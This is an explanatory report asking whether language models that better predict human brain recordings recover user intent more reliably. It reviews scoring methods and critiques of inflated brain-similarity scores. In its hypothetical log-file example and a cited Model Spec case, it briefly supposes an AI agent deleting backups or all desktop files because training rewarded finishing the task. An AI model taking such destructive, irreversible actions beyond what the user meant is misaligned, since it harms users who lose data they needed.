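# Does Similarity to the Human Brain Make AI Models Follow Instructions More Reliably?

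## The claim and what would make it true

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, partly resemble the human brain in how they process text. When a person and a model take in the same story, researchers can use the numbers inside the model to predict some of what a scanner records from the person's brain. Some researchers have suggested that models which resemble the brain more closely may be safer or easier to trust. They might also follow instructions more reliably, because people rarely spell out everything they want, and a model that resembled a human brain might fill in the rest the way a human would.

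Someone might tell an AI agent with access to a company's machines to "delete the old log files on the server." Log files are records that programs keep of what they do, and they pile up until somebody deletes them. A colleague would probably just do it, but the instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the result depends on. It doesn't say how old a file has to be, which server to clear if the company runs several, or whether copies in the backup folder count. Deletion may also be permanent, so a wrong guess could lose files the company needs.

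Some of these gaps have a shared default, an answer that most people would give. For example, hardly anyone who wants old logs deleted means the file that a program is currently writing to. Other gaps need private context, which is facts or preferences that only this user has and that the instruction does not state. The auditors may want twelve months of records, or the backup folder may hold the only remaining trace of last month's outage. A single word, such as "old", can involve both. Nearly everyone would agree that yesterday's log is not old and that a ten-year-old one is, but the exact cut-off depends on the company.

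One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a capable contractor on the first day of the job, who would leave the active log alone but would have no idea about the auditors. The contractor has a human brain, so even perfect similarity to one could not supply private context, which limits the claim before any evidence is considered. At most, similarity could help a model do what a good contractor does, which is to notice that the answer depends on something unsaid, and ask.

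Intent recovery means doing what the person wanted when the instruction did not fully specify it, whether by inferring the intent or by asking. Developers already treat it as a safety matter. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, describes a case much like the log-file one, in which a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to identify actions that are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

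### The terms

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. The pattern of activity that an input produces is the model's representation of that input. A brain has representations in the same sense, as patterns of activity across many nerve cells, but researchers can rarely record those cells directly in people. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve-cell activity. fMRI is slow. One set of recordings used in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) comes from eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time. Each word appeared for half a second and the scanner took one image every two seconds, so four words went by for each image. fMRI is also indirect, and Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) caution in *Getting Aligned on Representational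 Alignment* that indirect measures can distort or enhance features compared with the information available to the brain itself.

Brain similarity is how well a model's representations match recorded human brain activity for the same inputs. Researchers commonly score it by how accurately they can predict the recordings from the model. Many papers call it "brain alignment", but in AI safety "alignment" means getting a system to do what people want. Using the same word for both makes inferring one from the other seem easier than it is.

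A language model first learns to predict text, and all the training after that is called post-training. One part of post-training is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. In another common part, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers use its predictions to train the first model to give answers that people prefer. Post-training matters here because it competes with brain similarity as an explanation for good defaults. An agent might spare the active log file simply because raters marked down answers that didn't.

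Common ground, finally, is what two parties both know and know that they share. If the user and a colleague spent the morning repairing the test server, both know which machine "the server" means. Someone who overheard their conversation also knows, but that knowledge isn't common ground because the user has no reason to count on it. Psychologists have studied how people build common ground in conversation and how they misjudge it.

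### Where the claim comes from

Merlin and Toneva write that researchers propose that brain-aligned language models "may be safer and more trustworthy", citing *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues. That paper is a roadmap of about a hundred pages from the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder of neuroscience and longevity research. Its argument is broader and much more cautious than Merlin and Toneva's sentence.

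Mineault and colleagues start from the premise that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. Humans cope with unfamiliar conditions, cooperate, and understand pragmatics, the part of meaning that goes beyond the literal words. Mineault and colleagues reason that if these abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, neuroscience may have something to offer AI safety. They sort safety problems using a framework that DeepMind published in 2018. One of its categories is specification, which they describe as wanting AI systems to "do what we mean, not what we say". They explicitly include the correct reading of ambiguous instructions in this category, so it covers the log-file case.

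They propose copying only particular properties of the brain, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others think and want). Humans also wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of the whole brain would reproduce all of that. They warn that some ways of replicating neural systems could increase risk.

The passages most relevant to following instructions come from separate proposals that are easy to confuse. In the roadmap's chapter on sensory systems, Mineault and colleagues argue that an AI without the basic building blocks of human thought, such as a grasp of causality, context and social norms, may misinterpret what a human has specified in unfamiliar situations. In a chapter on cognitive architectures, which are formal models of how a mind processes information, they discuss inductive biases,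 the leanings that make a learner prefer some interpretations to others. They argue that human-like biases would favour reasonable readings of limited data and provide defaults under uncertainty, which is close to what the log-file agent needs. But they would instil these biases chiefly by training on human behaviour in experimental tasks, so the argument about defaults does not depend on a match with brain recordings.

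The argument about predictability has another basis. Anthony Zador, who contributed the chapter on evolution, worries about "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make, such as labelling a cow as a camel because it is standing on sand. He imagines a self-driving car with a safety record at least as good as a human driver's that, on rare occasions, swerves into a yard and runs over a child. People would find such a car unacceptable despite its record. The suggested remedy, which does not involve brain scores, is to train AI through stages that follow the order of evolution, in the expectation that its failures will then be easier to foresee.

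Brain recordings could also serve as training data. A model trained only on records of behaviour can imitate people's choices through a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Brain recordings might show something of how people reached those choices, so training on them could reward the right process as well as the right answer. Mineault and colleagues find this promising, but they wrote in 2024 that they had "yet to see a clear demonstration" of brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety. They added that before collecting such data on a large scale, someone would need to show where it adds value over behavioural data, which is easy to gather. They also call many of the approaches speculative and ask for better theory about when and why brain-inspired methods make a system safer.

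The roadmap presents these hopes separately. Linking them in sequence produces the claim that a language model with a higher brain score will be better at working out what its user meant, but the roadmap doesn't make that claim.

### The chain of links

For brain similarity to make the log-file agent more reliable, and for its user to benefit fully, five things have to hold:

1. The similarity score is real: it reflects a match between model and brain, and not an accident of the recordings, the chosen text or the scoring method.
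2. The match reflects shared concepts, including the ones the instruction depends on, such as what counts as old or as someone else's property.
3. Shared concepts lead the model to the same defaults that people would choose.
4. The model acts on those defaults, or asks when no default will do.
5. Users can predict when the model will fail, so they know when to spell things out.

The argument fails if any of its steps fails. A score could be high because the model and the brain both respond to something as simple as sentence length. Even a score without that problem could reflect grammar and have little to do with concepts. And sharing a concept means agreeing on what a word covers, which doesn't guarantee the same defaults, or judgements about what the person asking probably wants. For example, people who agree completely about what a log file is can still disagree about whether thirty days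 makes one old.

Even a model with the right default may not act on it. An agent could have the information that backups are probably off limits and still delete them, because its training rewarded finishing the task. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents with underspecified instructions to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Those two demands conflict in the log-file case, and how an agent balances them depends heavily on developers' choices in post-training.

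Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar outputs. Quicksort and bubblesort, two standard methods for sorting a list, go through different steps and return the same list. Two systems can also match early in processing and diverge later. Muttenthaler and colleagues still regard matching representations as one potential tool for matching behaviour, because a system's initial representations constrain what it will learn to output, and what it learns to output reshapes its representations.

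As the sorting example suggests, if a link is broken, brain similarity is not the reason to expect a model to follow instructions well. The model may still follow them well, because it may have reached human-like defaults by another route.

A long chain can also be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to. If, for illustration, each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the links before it hold, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. In practice, the links can hold to different degrees, and some are probably much more likely to hold than others. No published study seems to have measured brain similarity and intent recovery in the same models, so the evidence for each link has to be considered separately.

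Predictability is different from how often the agent gets things right. An agent that fails on one request in fifty, always by mishandling backups, may be easier to work with than one that fails on one in a hundred with no pattern, because users of the first can learn to mention backups.

### Three rival answers

If models with higher brain similarity turned out to handle vague instructions better, one explanation would be that similarity helps through the chain. In that case, raising a model's brain similarity while holding everything else equal should improve intent recovery. The gain should appear mostly where a shared default fills the gap in the instruction, because the contractor's problem with the auditors would remain.

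Another explanation is that similarity merely accompanies general capability. A larger model that has learned from more text might both predict brain recordings and follow instructions better because it is better at language. In that case, brain similarity would not help a buyer choose between equally capable models, and deliberately increasing it would not make a model follow instructions more reliably.

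The most uncomfortable possibility is that similarity mainly misleads users. If a model talks like a colleague, people may assume it knows what a colleague would know, and so leave more out of their instructions. Muttenthaler and colleagues raise a related risk, that closer representational matching could make it harder for people to detect that a model wrote a text. Testing whether similarity misleads users means studying users as well as models, to see whether users' confidence grows faster than the model's success and whether their instructions become less detailed. Users also respond to a model's manner, which could be very human even if the model's brain score, which they never see, is unremarkable.

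These answers can each be partly right, but one combination would be worse than it sounds. Suppose similarity helps an agent with shared defaults but not with requirements it hasn't been told about. The agent clears the logs a dozen times, leaves the active files alone, and picks the sensible server, so the user gradually stops adding details. Then the auditors ask for their twelve months of logs. The agent had no way of knowing they were needed, and the user didn't mention them because the agent had done well without such details.

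## Measuring how similar a model is to a human brain

Most researchers score a language model's similarity to the brain using an encoding model, which is a regression that predicts brain recordings from the language model's internal activity. Of the 25 recent fMRI studies that *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews, 22 used this method. A regression is a formula that estimates one quantity from others, such as a house's price from its floor area and age. Here it estimates the activity in a tiny piece of brain from the numbers inside the language model.

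### From a story to a score

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, followed the usual procedure with an unusually large amount of data. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. The scanner divided the brain into small cubes, called voxels, that were 2.6 millimetres a side. It took one reading per voxel every two seconds, or about 33,000 readings for each voxel.

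The researchers then fed transcripts of the same stories to a language model and stored the activity of one layer at each word. That activity is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest model they used and 12,288 in the largest.

Researchers next align the words with the brain images in time. Speakers say about six words in the two seconds between images (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023, *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*), so researchers blend the lists for neighbouring words into one list per image. The fMRI signal also lags several seconds behind the words, so Antonello and colleagues gave the regression the layer's activity from two, four, six and eight seconds before each image, which turned the 768 numbers into 3,072 predictors.

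For a single voxel, let y be the column of readings, X the table of predictors with one row per image, and w the weights that set how much each predictor counts. Ridge regression chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second adds up the squared weights, so that large weights carry a cost, and λ sets how high the cost is. The best weights have an exact formula, in which I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere):

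ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Without the penalty (λ = 0), the regression would fit the noise in the recordings along with the signal, because many of the predictors overlap and there can be almost as many predictors as readings. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the weights on part of the training data with several values of λ and keep the value that best predicts the rest. They repeat this for each of the brain's more than 80,000 voxels.

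A penalty can only partly make up for having too few readings. In the largest model, four copies of the layer make 49,152 predictors for 33,000 readings. Antonello and colleagues found that scores rose with model size up to about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and then levelled off. They suspect this happened because there were too few readings relative to predictors. If so, we can learn little from it about whether still larger models resemble the brain more.

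Finally, the researchers take a story that played no part in the fitting, compute the predicted readings ŷ = Xŵ from the model's activity on that story, and correlate them with the real ones:

r = cov(y, ŷ) / (sd(y) × sd(ŷ))

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two series rise and fall together, and sd is the standard deviation of each series. A value of 1 means the prediction follows the recording perfectly, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Averaging r over voxels and people gives the language model's score for that layer.

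The regression predicts the brain recording from the model's numbers, not the reverse. It can give weight to the few hundred numbers that help and almost none to the rest, so a language model may contain a great deal that no brain does without lowering its score. Accurate prediction shows only that a weighted sum of the model's numbers can reproduce part of the recording. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, warns that this can happen for reasons that have little to do with shared mechanisms. Antonello and colleagues' claim that accurate prediction across new stimuli means a model "must use similar representations to the brain" therefore seems too strong.

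### The noise ceiling

If someone hears the same story twice, the two brain recordings will differ because the scanner is noisy and attention wanders. No model could predict that noise, so even a perfect one would score below 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach on the data, and researchers often divide r by it.

One way to estimate the ceiling is to play the same test story several times. Antonello and colleagues played one story ten times and averaged the recordings, which cancels some of the noise. If N is the number of repeats and q is the ratio of noise to signal in a single recording (both measured as variance), the ceiling is

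c = 1 / √(1 + q/N)

and the normalised score is r/c.

If a voxel carries four times as much noise as signal (q = 4), the ceiling is 0.45 for one hearing and 0.85 for the average of ten. A model with a raw correlation of 0.30 on the single hearing has a normalised score of 0.67. On the ten-hearing average, the same model would have a raw correlation of about 0.57. Raw scores from different laboratories are hard to compare because they change with the number of hearings averaged, even for the same model.

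When a voxel has hardly any signal, its ceiling c is close to zero, and dividing by it can push the normalised score above 1. To limit this, Antonello and colleagues treated every ceiling below 0.25 as 0.25, while LeBel and colleagues set the floor at 0.3.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, instead set their ceiling by predicting one person's recordings from everyone else's and extrapolating to an infinitely large group. This ceiling estimates how well the best possible model of an average human could do. It suits a claim about shared defaults well because it reflects only what people have in common.

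Normalised scores are also easy to misread as the percentage of brain activity explained. *TRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting the brain activity of people watching films, reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and equates it with 54 per cent of the explainable variance. But explained variance scales with the square of the correlation, so the figure should be nearer 30 per cent.

### Comparing which things go together

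Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with a brain without using regression. Researchers calculate how far apart each pair of items is within each system, then check whether the two tables of distances agree. This works even though researchers can't tell which voxel should correspond to which number in a language model. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the logic of RSA to 1970 work by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who compared the relations among items rather than the items themselves.

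The items dog, wolf, car and bus make six pairs. The distances below are invented. In a real study, the model's distance between two items might be 1 minus the correlation between its lists of numbers for them, and the human distance could come from brain recordings or from people's ratings of how alike the items are.

| Pair | Human distance | Model distance | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
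| dog–wolf | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–car | 0.90 | 0.70 | 5 | 3 |
| dog–bus | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3 | 5 |
| wolf–car | 0.95 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 |
| wolf–bus | 0.85 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| car–bus | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 |

The two systems disagree only about whether a dog is further from a car or from a bus. Those two pairs each differ by two places in rank, so the squared differences in rank, d², add up to 8. With n = 6 pairs, the rank correlation is

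ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77

An ordinary correlation on the same distances gives 0.95. It is higher than the rank correlation because the distances whose order differs between the systems are only about 0.1 apart in each system, and ranking turns that small gap into a shift of two places out of six. A paper could legitimately report either correlation.

A high RSA score may reflect a coarse division that almost any system would make. In the example, a system that could only tell animals from vehicles, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between them, would have a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human table, higher than the model's. The log-file agent needs finer distinctions, such as where "old" begins. Real studies use far more items (384 sentences give 73,536 pairs), but the score still depends on which distinctions the items require.

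Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative. It starts from tables of similarities instead of distances. In the simplest version, researchers subtract each unit's average activity, then multiply two items' lists number by number and add up the products to get the similarity of that pair. With K as one system's finished table and L as the other's,

CKA = ΣKL / √(ΣK² × ΣL²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Unlike a rank correlation, CKA takes account of how large the similarities are, so a few very strong ones can dominate it.

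### What the people in the scanner were doing

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of brain recordings, which researchers usually refer to by author and year. Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) made theirs for the reverse purpose, using brain activity to work out what someone was reading, in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*. Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues (2014) recorded the Harry Potter readers for *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions*. LeBel and colleagues took their stories from *The Moth*, a podcast of true stories people tell about their own lives.

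| Recordings | People | Material | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira 2018 | 8 in one experiment, 6 in another | 384 and 243 sentences in short passages, three times each | Read attentively |
| Blank 2014 | 5 | 8 stories of about five minutes | Listened |
| Wehbe 2014 | 8 | One chapter, about 5,000 words in 45 minutes | Read word by word |
| Moth stories | 8 | 27 stories, about 6 hours | Listened |

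The numbers vary slightly by source. For example, Schrimpf and colleagues count nine readers in the larger Pereira experiment. Three of the Moth listeners also heard dozens more stories, which gave studies such as Antonello's so much data per person. Researchers have also used Reading Brain, another set of recordings from readers, to compare models of different sizes, with and without instruction tuning. Narratives is probably the collection with the most participants. *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* describes 345 people and 27 spoken stories, though the stories total only about 4.6 hours.

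In all of these, people read or listen, and nobody carries out a request. The Pereira passages are mostly in the style of Wikipedia, on topics such as accordions and natural disasters, and the Moth stories are monologues in which the speaker asks nothing of the listener. This hasn't changed much in newer work. The listeners in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, from July 2026, also heard Moth stories and made no responses.

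Someone who reads "delete the old log files on the server" in a scanner only has to understand the instruction, without filling in the details it leaves out or carrying it out. Scores from these recordings can therefore be evidence of how a model processes text, but they are not direct evidence of how an agent chooses a default and acts on it.

### Choices that change the score

Each layer of a language model has its own score for similarity to the brain, and papers commonly report the highest. Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, did so for models with up to dozens of layers. Antonello and colleagues found that OPT models matched the brain best about three quarters of the way through, while LLaMA models did so much earlier, so comparing them at any fixed depth, instead of at their best layers, would favour one family over the other.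 Depth may also correspond to the timing of brain responses. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* links the order of layers in two language models to the order of responses in Broca's area, a language region at the front of the brain. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance, and deeper models benefit more because they have more layers to choose from. Choosing the layer on one part of the recordings and scoring it on another removes most of that advantage, and Schrimpf and colleagues ran a check of this sort.

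The layer that best matches brain activity is usually somewhere in the middle of the model, so the reported score leaves out the later processing that leads to an agent's decision, such as deleting a file.

The choice of brain region matters even more for this question. Many studies score only the language network, a set of areas at the front and side of the brain that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. This suits research on language, and Schrimpf and colleagues found higher scores there than elsewhere. However, *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a score misses some of the brain activity related to the task a person is doing. Gao and colleagues scanned 52 people who read sentences under six conditions, from pressing a button at the end to answering questions about the meaning. The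 language network responded strongly in every condition. The multiple-demand network, a separate system that is active in many kinds of difficult thinking, gave a clearer indication of which task people were doing. Gao and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly extracts information from the words, while the multiple-demand network works out the appropriate response.

The log-file agent has to work out the appropriate response. Measuring the multiple-demand network instead wouldn't alone solve the problem. Earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite found no response there when people read or listened passively, so the standard recordings would be of little use. Researchers would need to scan people while they deal with requests, including vague ones.

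The amount of brain data can affect scores more than differences between models do. Antonello and colleagues found that using ten times as many training stories raised the score by 122 per cent, while making the model ten times larger raised it by about 4.4 per cent. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same recordings, and even then the ranking of models can change from one dataset to another. Across the 43 models that Schrimpf and colleagues tested, scores on the two Pereira experiments correlated at 0.94, but scores on the Pereira and Blank datasets correlated at only 0.63.

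Researchers must also decide which recordings to hold out. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted the regression on 80 per cent of the stimuli, tested it on the remaining 20 per cent and rotated until every part had served as the test set. This makes the most of a small dataset. With longer recordings, researchers can hold out continuous stretches, as in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), or a whole story. Holding out a whole story is the harder and more convincing test. A random split can put neighbouring sentences and brain images in both the training and test sets, and neighbouring sentences share a topic, while neighbouring images share slow drifts in the signal.

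An encoding model is good at finding information in a layer even when it is mixed with much else. RSA and CKA compare the layer as a whole, so irrelevant activity can lower their scores, but they have no fitted weights that might inflate a model's score. Agreement between the methods is reassuring. Aw and colleagues report that their main trends held under all three, and Schrimpf and colleagues confirmed theirs by comparing distance tables.

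### The results that made the field

Researchers had been predicting brain activity from word statistics for years before Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models by the same method in 2021. The best, GPT2-xl, reached almost 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on the Pereira recordings. Earlier models had typically captured 30 to 50 per cent of the predictable signal. Many later statements that language models process text as brains do are based on this result.

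That result was less sweeping than it sounds, because the ceiling on those recordings was 0.32, so a perfect normalised score meant a raw correlation of about 0.32. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from single cells in the monkey visual system. On the Blank stories, where context builds up over minutes, GPT2-xl scored 32 per cent of a ceiling of 0.20.

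Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Performance on a standard set of other language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, had no detectable relationship with brain scores. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system is itself built for prediction. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) reached a related conclusion with a much larger group of 102 people who read 400 isolated sentences.

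Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used faster recordings in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers could use the statistical properties of a word to predict some of the brain's activity up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker said that word, which suggests that listeners anticipate words without being told to. In a separate test, 50 other people guessed each next word of the same podcast and were right 28 per cent of the time. How predictable each word was for them correlated at 0.79 with how predictable it was for GPT-2.

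Guessing how a story continues loosely resembles guessing what a person meant, since both draw on what people usually say and do. But the instruction "Delete the old log files" doesn't give a cut-off date, and being able to predict its last word would not help anyone work out that date.

Researchers still dispute whether prediction is what models and brains share. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* offers a rival account, in which learning to predict text is a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including predicting brain activity. One of the findings from 2021 fits neither account easily. Schrimpf and colleagues also scored their models before any training, when their weights were still random, and untrained GPT2-xl still reached about 51 per cent of the ceiling on average. They saw this as a sign that a model's architecture matters, but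 it also means that a model can reach about half of the ceiling without learning anything from text.

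## Checking what a high similarity score means

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, traced the untrained model's score on the Pereira passages to two simple properties of each sentence, its length in words and its position in the passage. Brain activity varies with both, and so does the activity of a model with random weights.

GPT-2 marks each word with a list of numbers for its position in the text. In an untrained model these lists are random, but a given position always gets the same list, so sentences at the same point in different passages have similar representations. The representations also reflect sentence length. One step in the network turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly above zero, and the researchers add up the outputs for all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences have larger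 totals. A regression on length and position alone predicted the recordings better than any regression that included the untrained model. The untrained model's score on these recordings is therefore not evidence that the architecture itself is brain-like.

Readers can check a high brain score by comparing it with the score of a much cruder description of the text on the same recordings. They can also test whether the match holds when the words stay the same and only their roles in the sentence change, and whether brain activity predicts the model as well as the model predicts brain activity.

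### Simple features that predict the recordings

Trained models score higher than untrained ones, and Feghhi and colleagues looked for why. They started with sentence length and position, then added richer descriptions step by step. They first added static word embeddings, which represent each word's meaning with a fixed list of numbers, so "log" gets the same list in "log file" and "log fire". They then added lists that separate the senses of a word, followed by a description of each sentence's grammar.

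The table shows the share of variance in the language network that each set of predictors explained, with whole passages held out for testing. Each row also includes the features from the rows above it, except the row for GPT2-xl alone.

| Predictors | Larger Pereira experiment | Smaller Pereira experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| Adding static word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% |
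| Adding word senses and grammar | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| GPT2-xl alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Adding GPT2-xl to the simpler features | 3.19% | 4.49% |

All the figures are low, partly because the recordings are noisy. A word list with length and position predicted the recordings better than GPT2-xl in the smaller experiment, but worse in the larger one. There, GPT2-xl also predicted part of the recordings that even the richest set of simple features could not.

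Two predictors can have equal scores and still predict different parts of a recording. To measure the overlap, Feghhi and colleagues fitted the simple features and the language model together. If R² is the share of variance that a set of predictors accounts for, the share of the language model's success that the simple features also cover is

Ω = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(model)

Suppose the language model alone predicts 4 per cent of the variance, the simple features alone predict 3.5 per cent, and the two together predict 4.3 per cent. The language model adds 0.8 points to the simple features, a fifth of the 4 per cent it predicts alone, so Ω is 80 per cent. In the real data, length, position and static word embeddings accounted for 81 per cent of the variance that GPT2-xl predicted in the larger experiment and 90 per cent in the smaller one.

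*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to all three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In the third set, recorded from electrodes on the brains of five people who read 52 sentences, a word's position in its sentence accounted for more than 80 per cent of the brain activity that GPT2-xl could predict. In the Blank stories, position and the rate of words accounted for nearly all of what the model could predict, largely because brain activity changes in a regular way at the start of a story. Three other language models, including a recent one from the Llama family, gave similar results.

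Position may predict brain activity because it stands in for something else. In the electrode recordings, activity rises from word to word, and earlier research linked that rise to people building up the meaning of the sentence. Hadidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the prediction comes from position itself or from the language that goes with it. The recordings can't separate the two, which makes them weaker evidence that the model and the brain share concepts, but this doesn't show that they share none.

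### Test sentences next to training sentences

The way researchers split their recordings can inflate a score even more. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets, so a sentence could be in one set and its neighbour from the same passage in the other. Recordings of neighbouring sentences resemble each other whatever the words mean, so a predictor that gives neighbouring sentences similar numbers will score well even if those numbers have nothing to do with language.

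Hadidi and colleagues built a predictor that contains no text. It gives every sentence its own slot in a long list, then spreads each sentence's value over neighbouring slots in the same passage. In a four-sentence passage, the second sentence might get 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the third 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, with zeros in the slots of every other passage. When sentences were shuffled before being split into training and test sets, this predictor matched or beat GPT2-xl on all three sets of recordings. It accounted for more than 80 per cent of GPT2-xl's success on the Pereira passages. When whole passages were held out, the predictor scored zero by design, because a new passage shares no slots with the old ones. GPT2-xl's score also fell, but stayed above zero.

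Shuffling inflates some scores more than others, so it changes which models and layers score highest. On the Pereira passages, GPT2-xl's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled sentences, but its middle layers scored highest when whole passages were held out. The best-known finding from 2021 was that models that predict the next word better also predict the brain better. It disappeared on these recordings once Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages and left static word embeddings out of the comparison. A model's rank on one set of recordings was also a poor guide to its rank on another. When every model's activity was read out with the same method, only one of nine such comparisons was significant.

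Hadidi and colleagues found only one study that shuffled its data among 28 that used other recordings, and they say their study is not a blanket critique of the field. Antonello and colleagues had already dropped the first 100 seconds of each test story because activity changes in a regular way there. But only one of the eight studies that Hadidi and colleagues identified as shuffling clearly said that it did, so a paper that doesn't explain how it split its data deserves some suspicion.

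### Who did what to whom

A score can pass these checks and still reflect little more than vocabulary. Most sentences in a typical experiment are about different things, so a system can tell them apart just by which words they contain. Following an instruction often requires more than knowing its words. "Copy the logs from the test server to the backup server" has the same words as "Copy the logs from the backup server to the test server", and an agent that confused them might overwrite the only good copy.

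To address this problem, one team of researchers had 30 people read 108 short sentences four times each in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most. They asked occasional questions to keep the readers attentive. The sentences came in six groups. Those in a group shared most of their words, but in some of them the words had swapped roles, much as "The guard followed the thief" becomes "The thief followed the guard".

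The researchers then used RSA to compare the brain recordings with four kinds of system. The simplest averaged the static embeddings of the words and ignored their order. The second group consisted of several transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. The third system drew a graph of the relations in each sentence. The fourth, a hybrid, sorted the words into roles, such as who acts and who is acted on, and compared sentences role by role.

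Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every system matched the brain to some extent, and the crude average did about as well as the transformers. The 918 pairs with largely shared words told the systems apart:

| System | Correlation with brain recordings | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Graph of relations | 0.05 | 0.53 |
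| Hybrid, sorted by role | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The ratings came from 502 other people, who judged how similar the sentences were in meaning. A negative correlation means that sentence pairs the system represents as more similar tend to have less similar representations in the brain. This happens when a system represents "The guard followed the thief" and "The thief followed the guard" as nearly identical.

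The transformers did significantly worse than the hybrid on the brain recordings, though the hybrid itself scored only 0.07. The comparison may also have put the transformers at a disadvantage, because RSA could miss information about roles among everything else a transformer represents. Most of the transformers in the main comparison also produce a single summary of a sentence, unlike chatbots. The team examined Llama 3 layer by layer and found slightly positive correlations in two early layers and negative ones in the later layers. The transformers came much closer to the hybrid's performance on people's ratings.

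To build the hybrid, the researchers had GPT-4, itself a transformer, label the role of each part of the sentence. So the system that came closest to the brain relied on a transformer to work out who did what to whom, even though the transformers' own representations matched the brain poorly. The researchers accept that language models interpret sentence structure well, but dispute that the models represent it as people do. For the log-file agent, this is reassuring about copying files in the right direction, but it suggests that the skill doesn't come from a brain-like representation of the sentence.

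### Predicting the model from the brain

An encoding model's score doesn't account for features that the network has and the brain lacks. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an attempt to measure those extra features. Sabine Muzellec, Kohitij Kar and their colleagues studied networks that recognise objects in images, not language models. They used 1,320 pictures of ten objects, such as a bear, a chair and a face, against various backgrounds, and another 300 that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other stylised forms.

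The networks predicted the activity of neurons in primate brains fairly well. When the researchers used the neurons to predict the networks' internal features instead, many features were much harder to predict. The researchers didn't find the same imbalance when they compared one brain with another, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the limited sample of neurons.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. This result would fail that standard, though few papers on language models apply one so strict. Reversing the test, by predicting the model from brain recordings, would also be harder with language. Researchers usually record brain responses to language with fMRI, where each voxel blends the activity of a very large number of nerve cells, so a failure to predict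 the model might come from the scanner's limited resolution.

Even so, the York experiment bears on whether users can predict an agent's mistakes. A network may recognise a chair using some features that it shares with the brain and others that it doesn't. Both kinds lead to "chair" on ordinary pictures, so nobody notices the difference. On a strange picture, the unshared features could produce the kind of alien error that worried Zador. The York team also found that the parts of the networks that match the brain predict human behaviour better than the parts that don't. This is some of the best evidence in this report that similarity matters, but it applies only to the matching parts, and a forward score doesn't measure how much of the network they make up.

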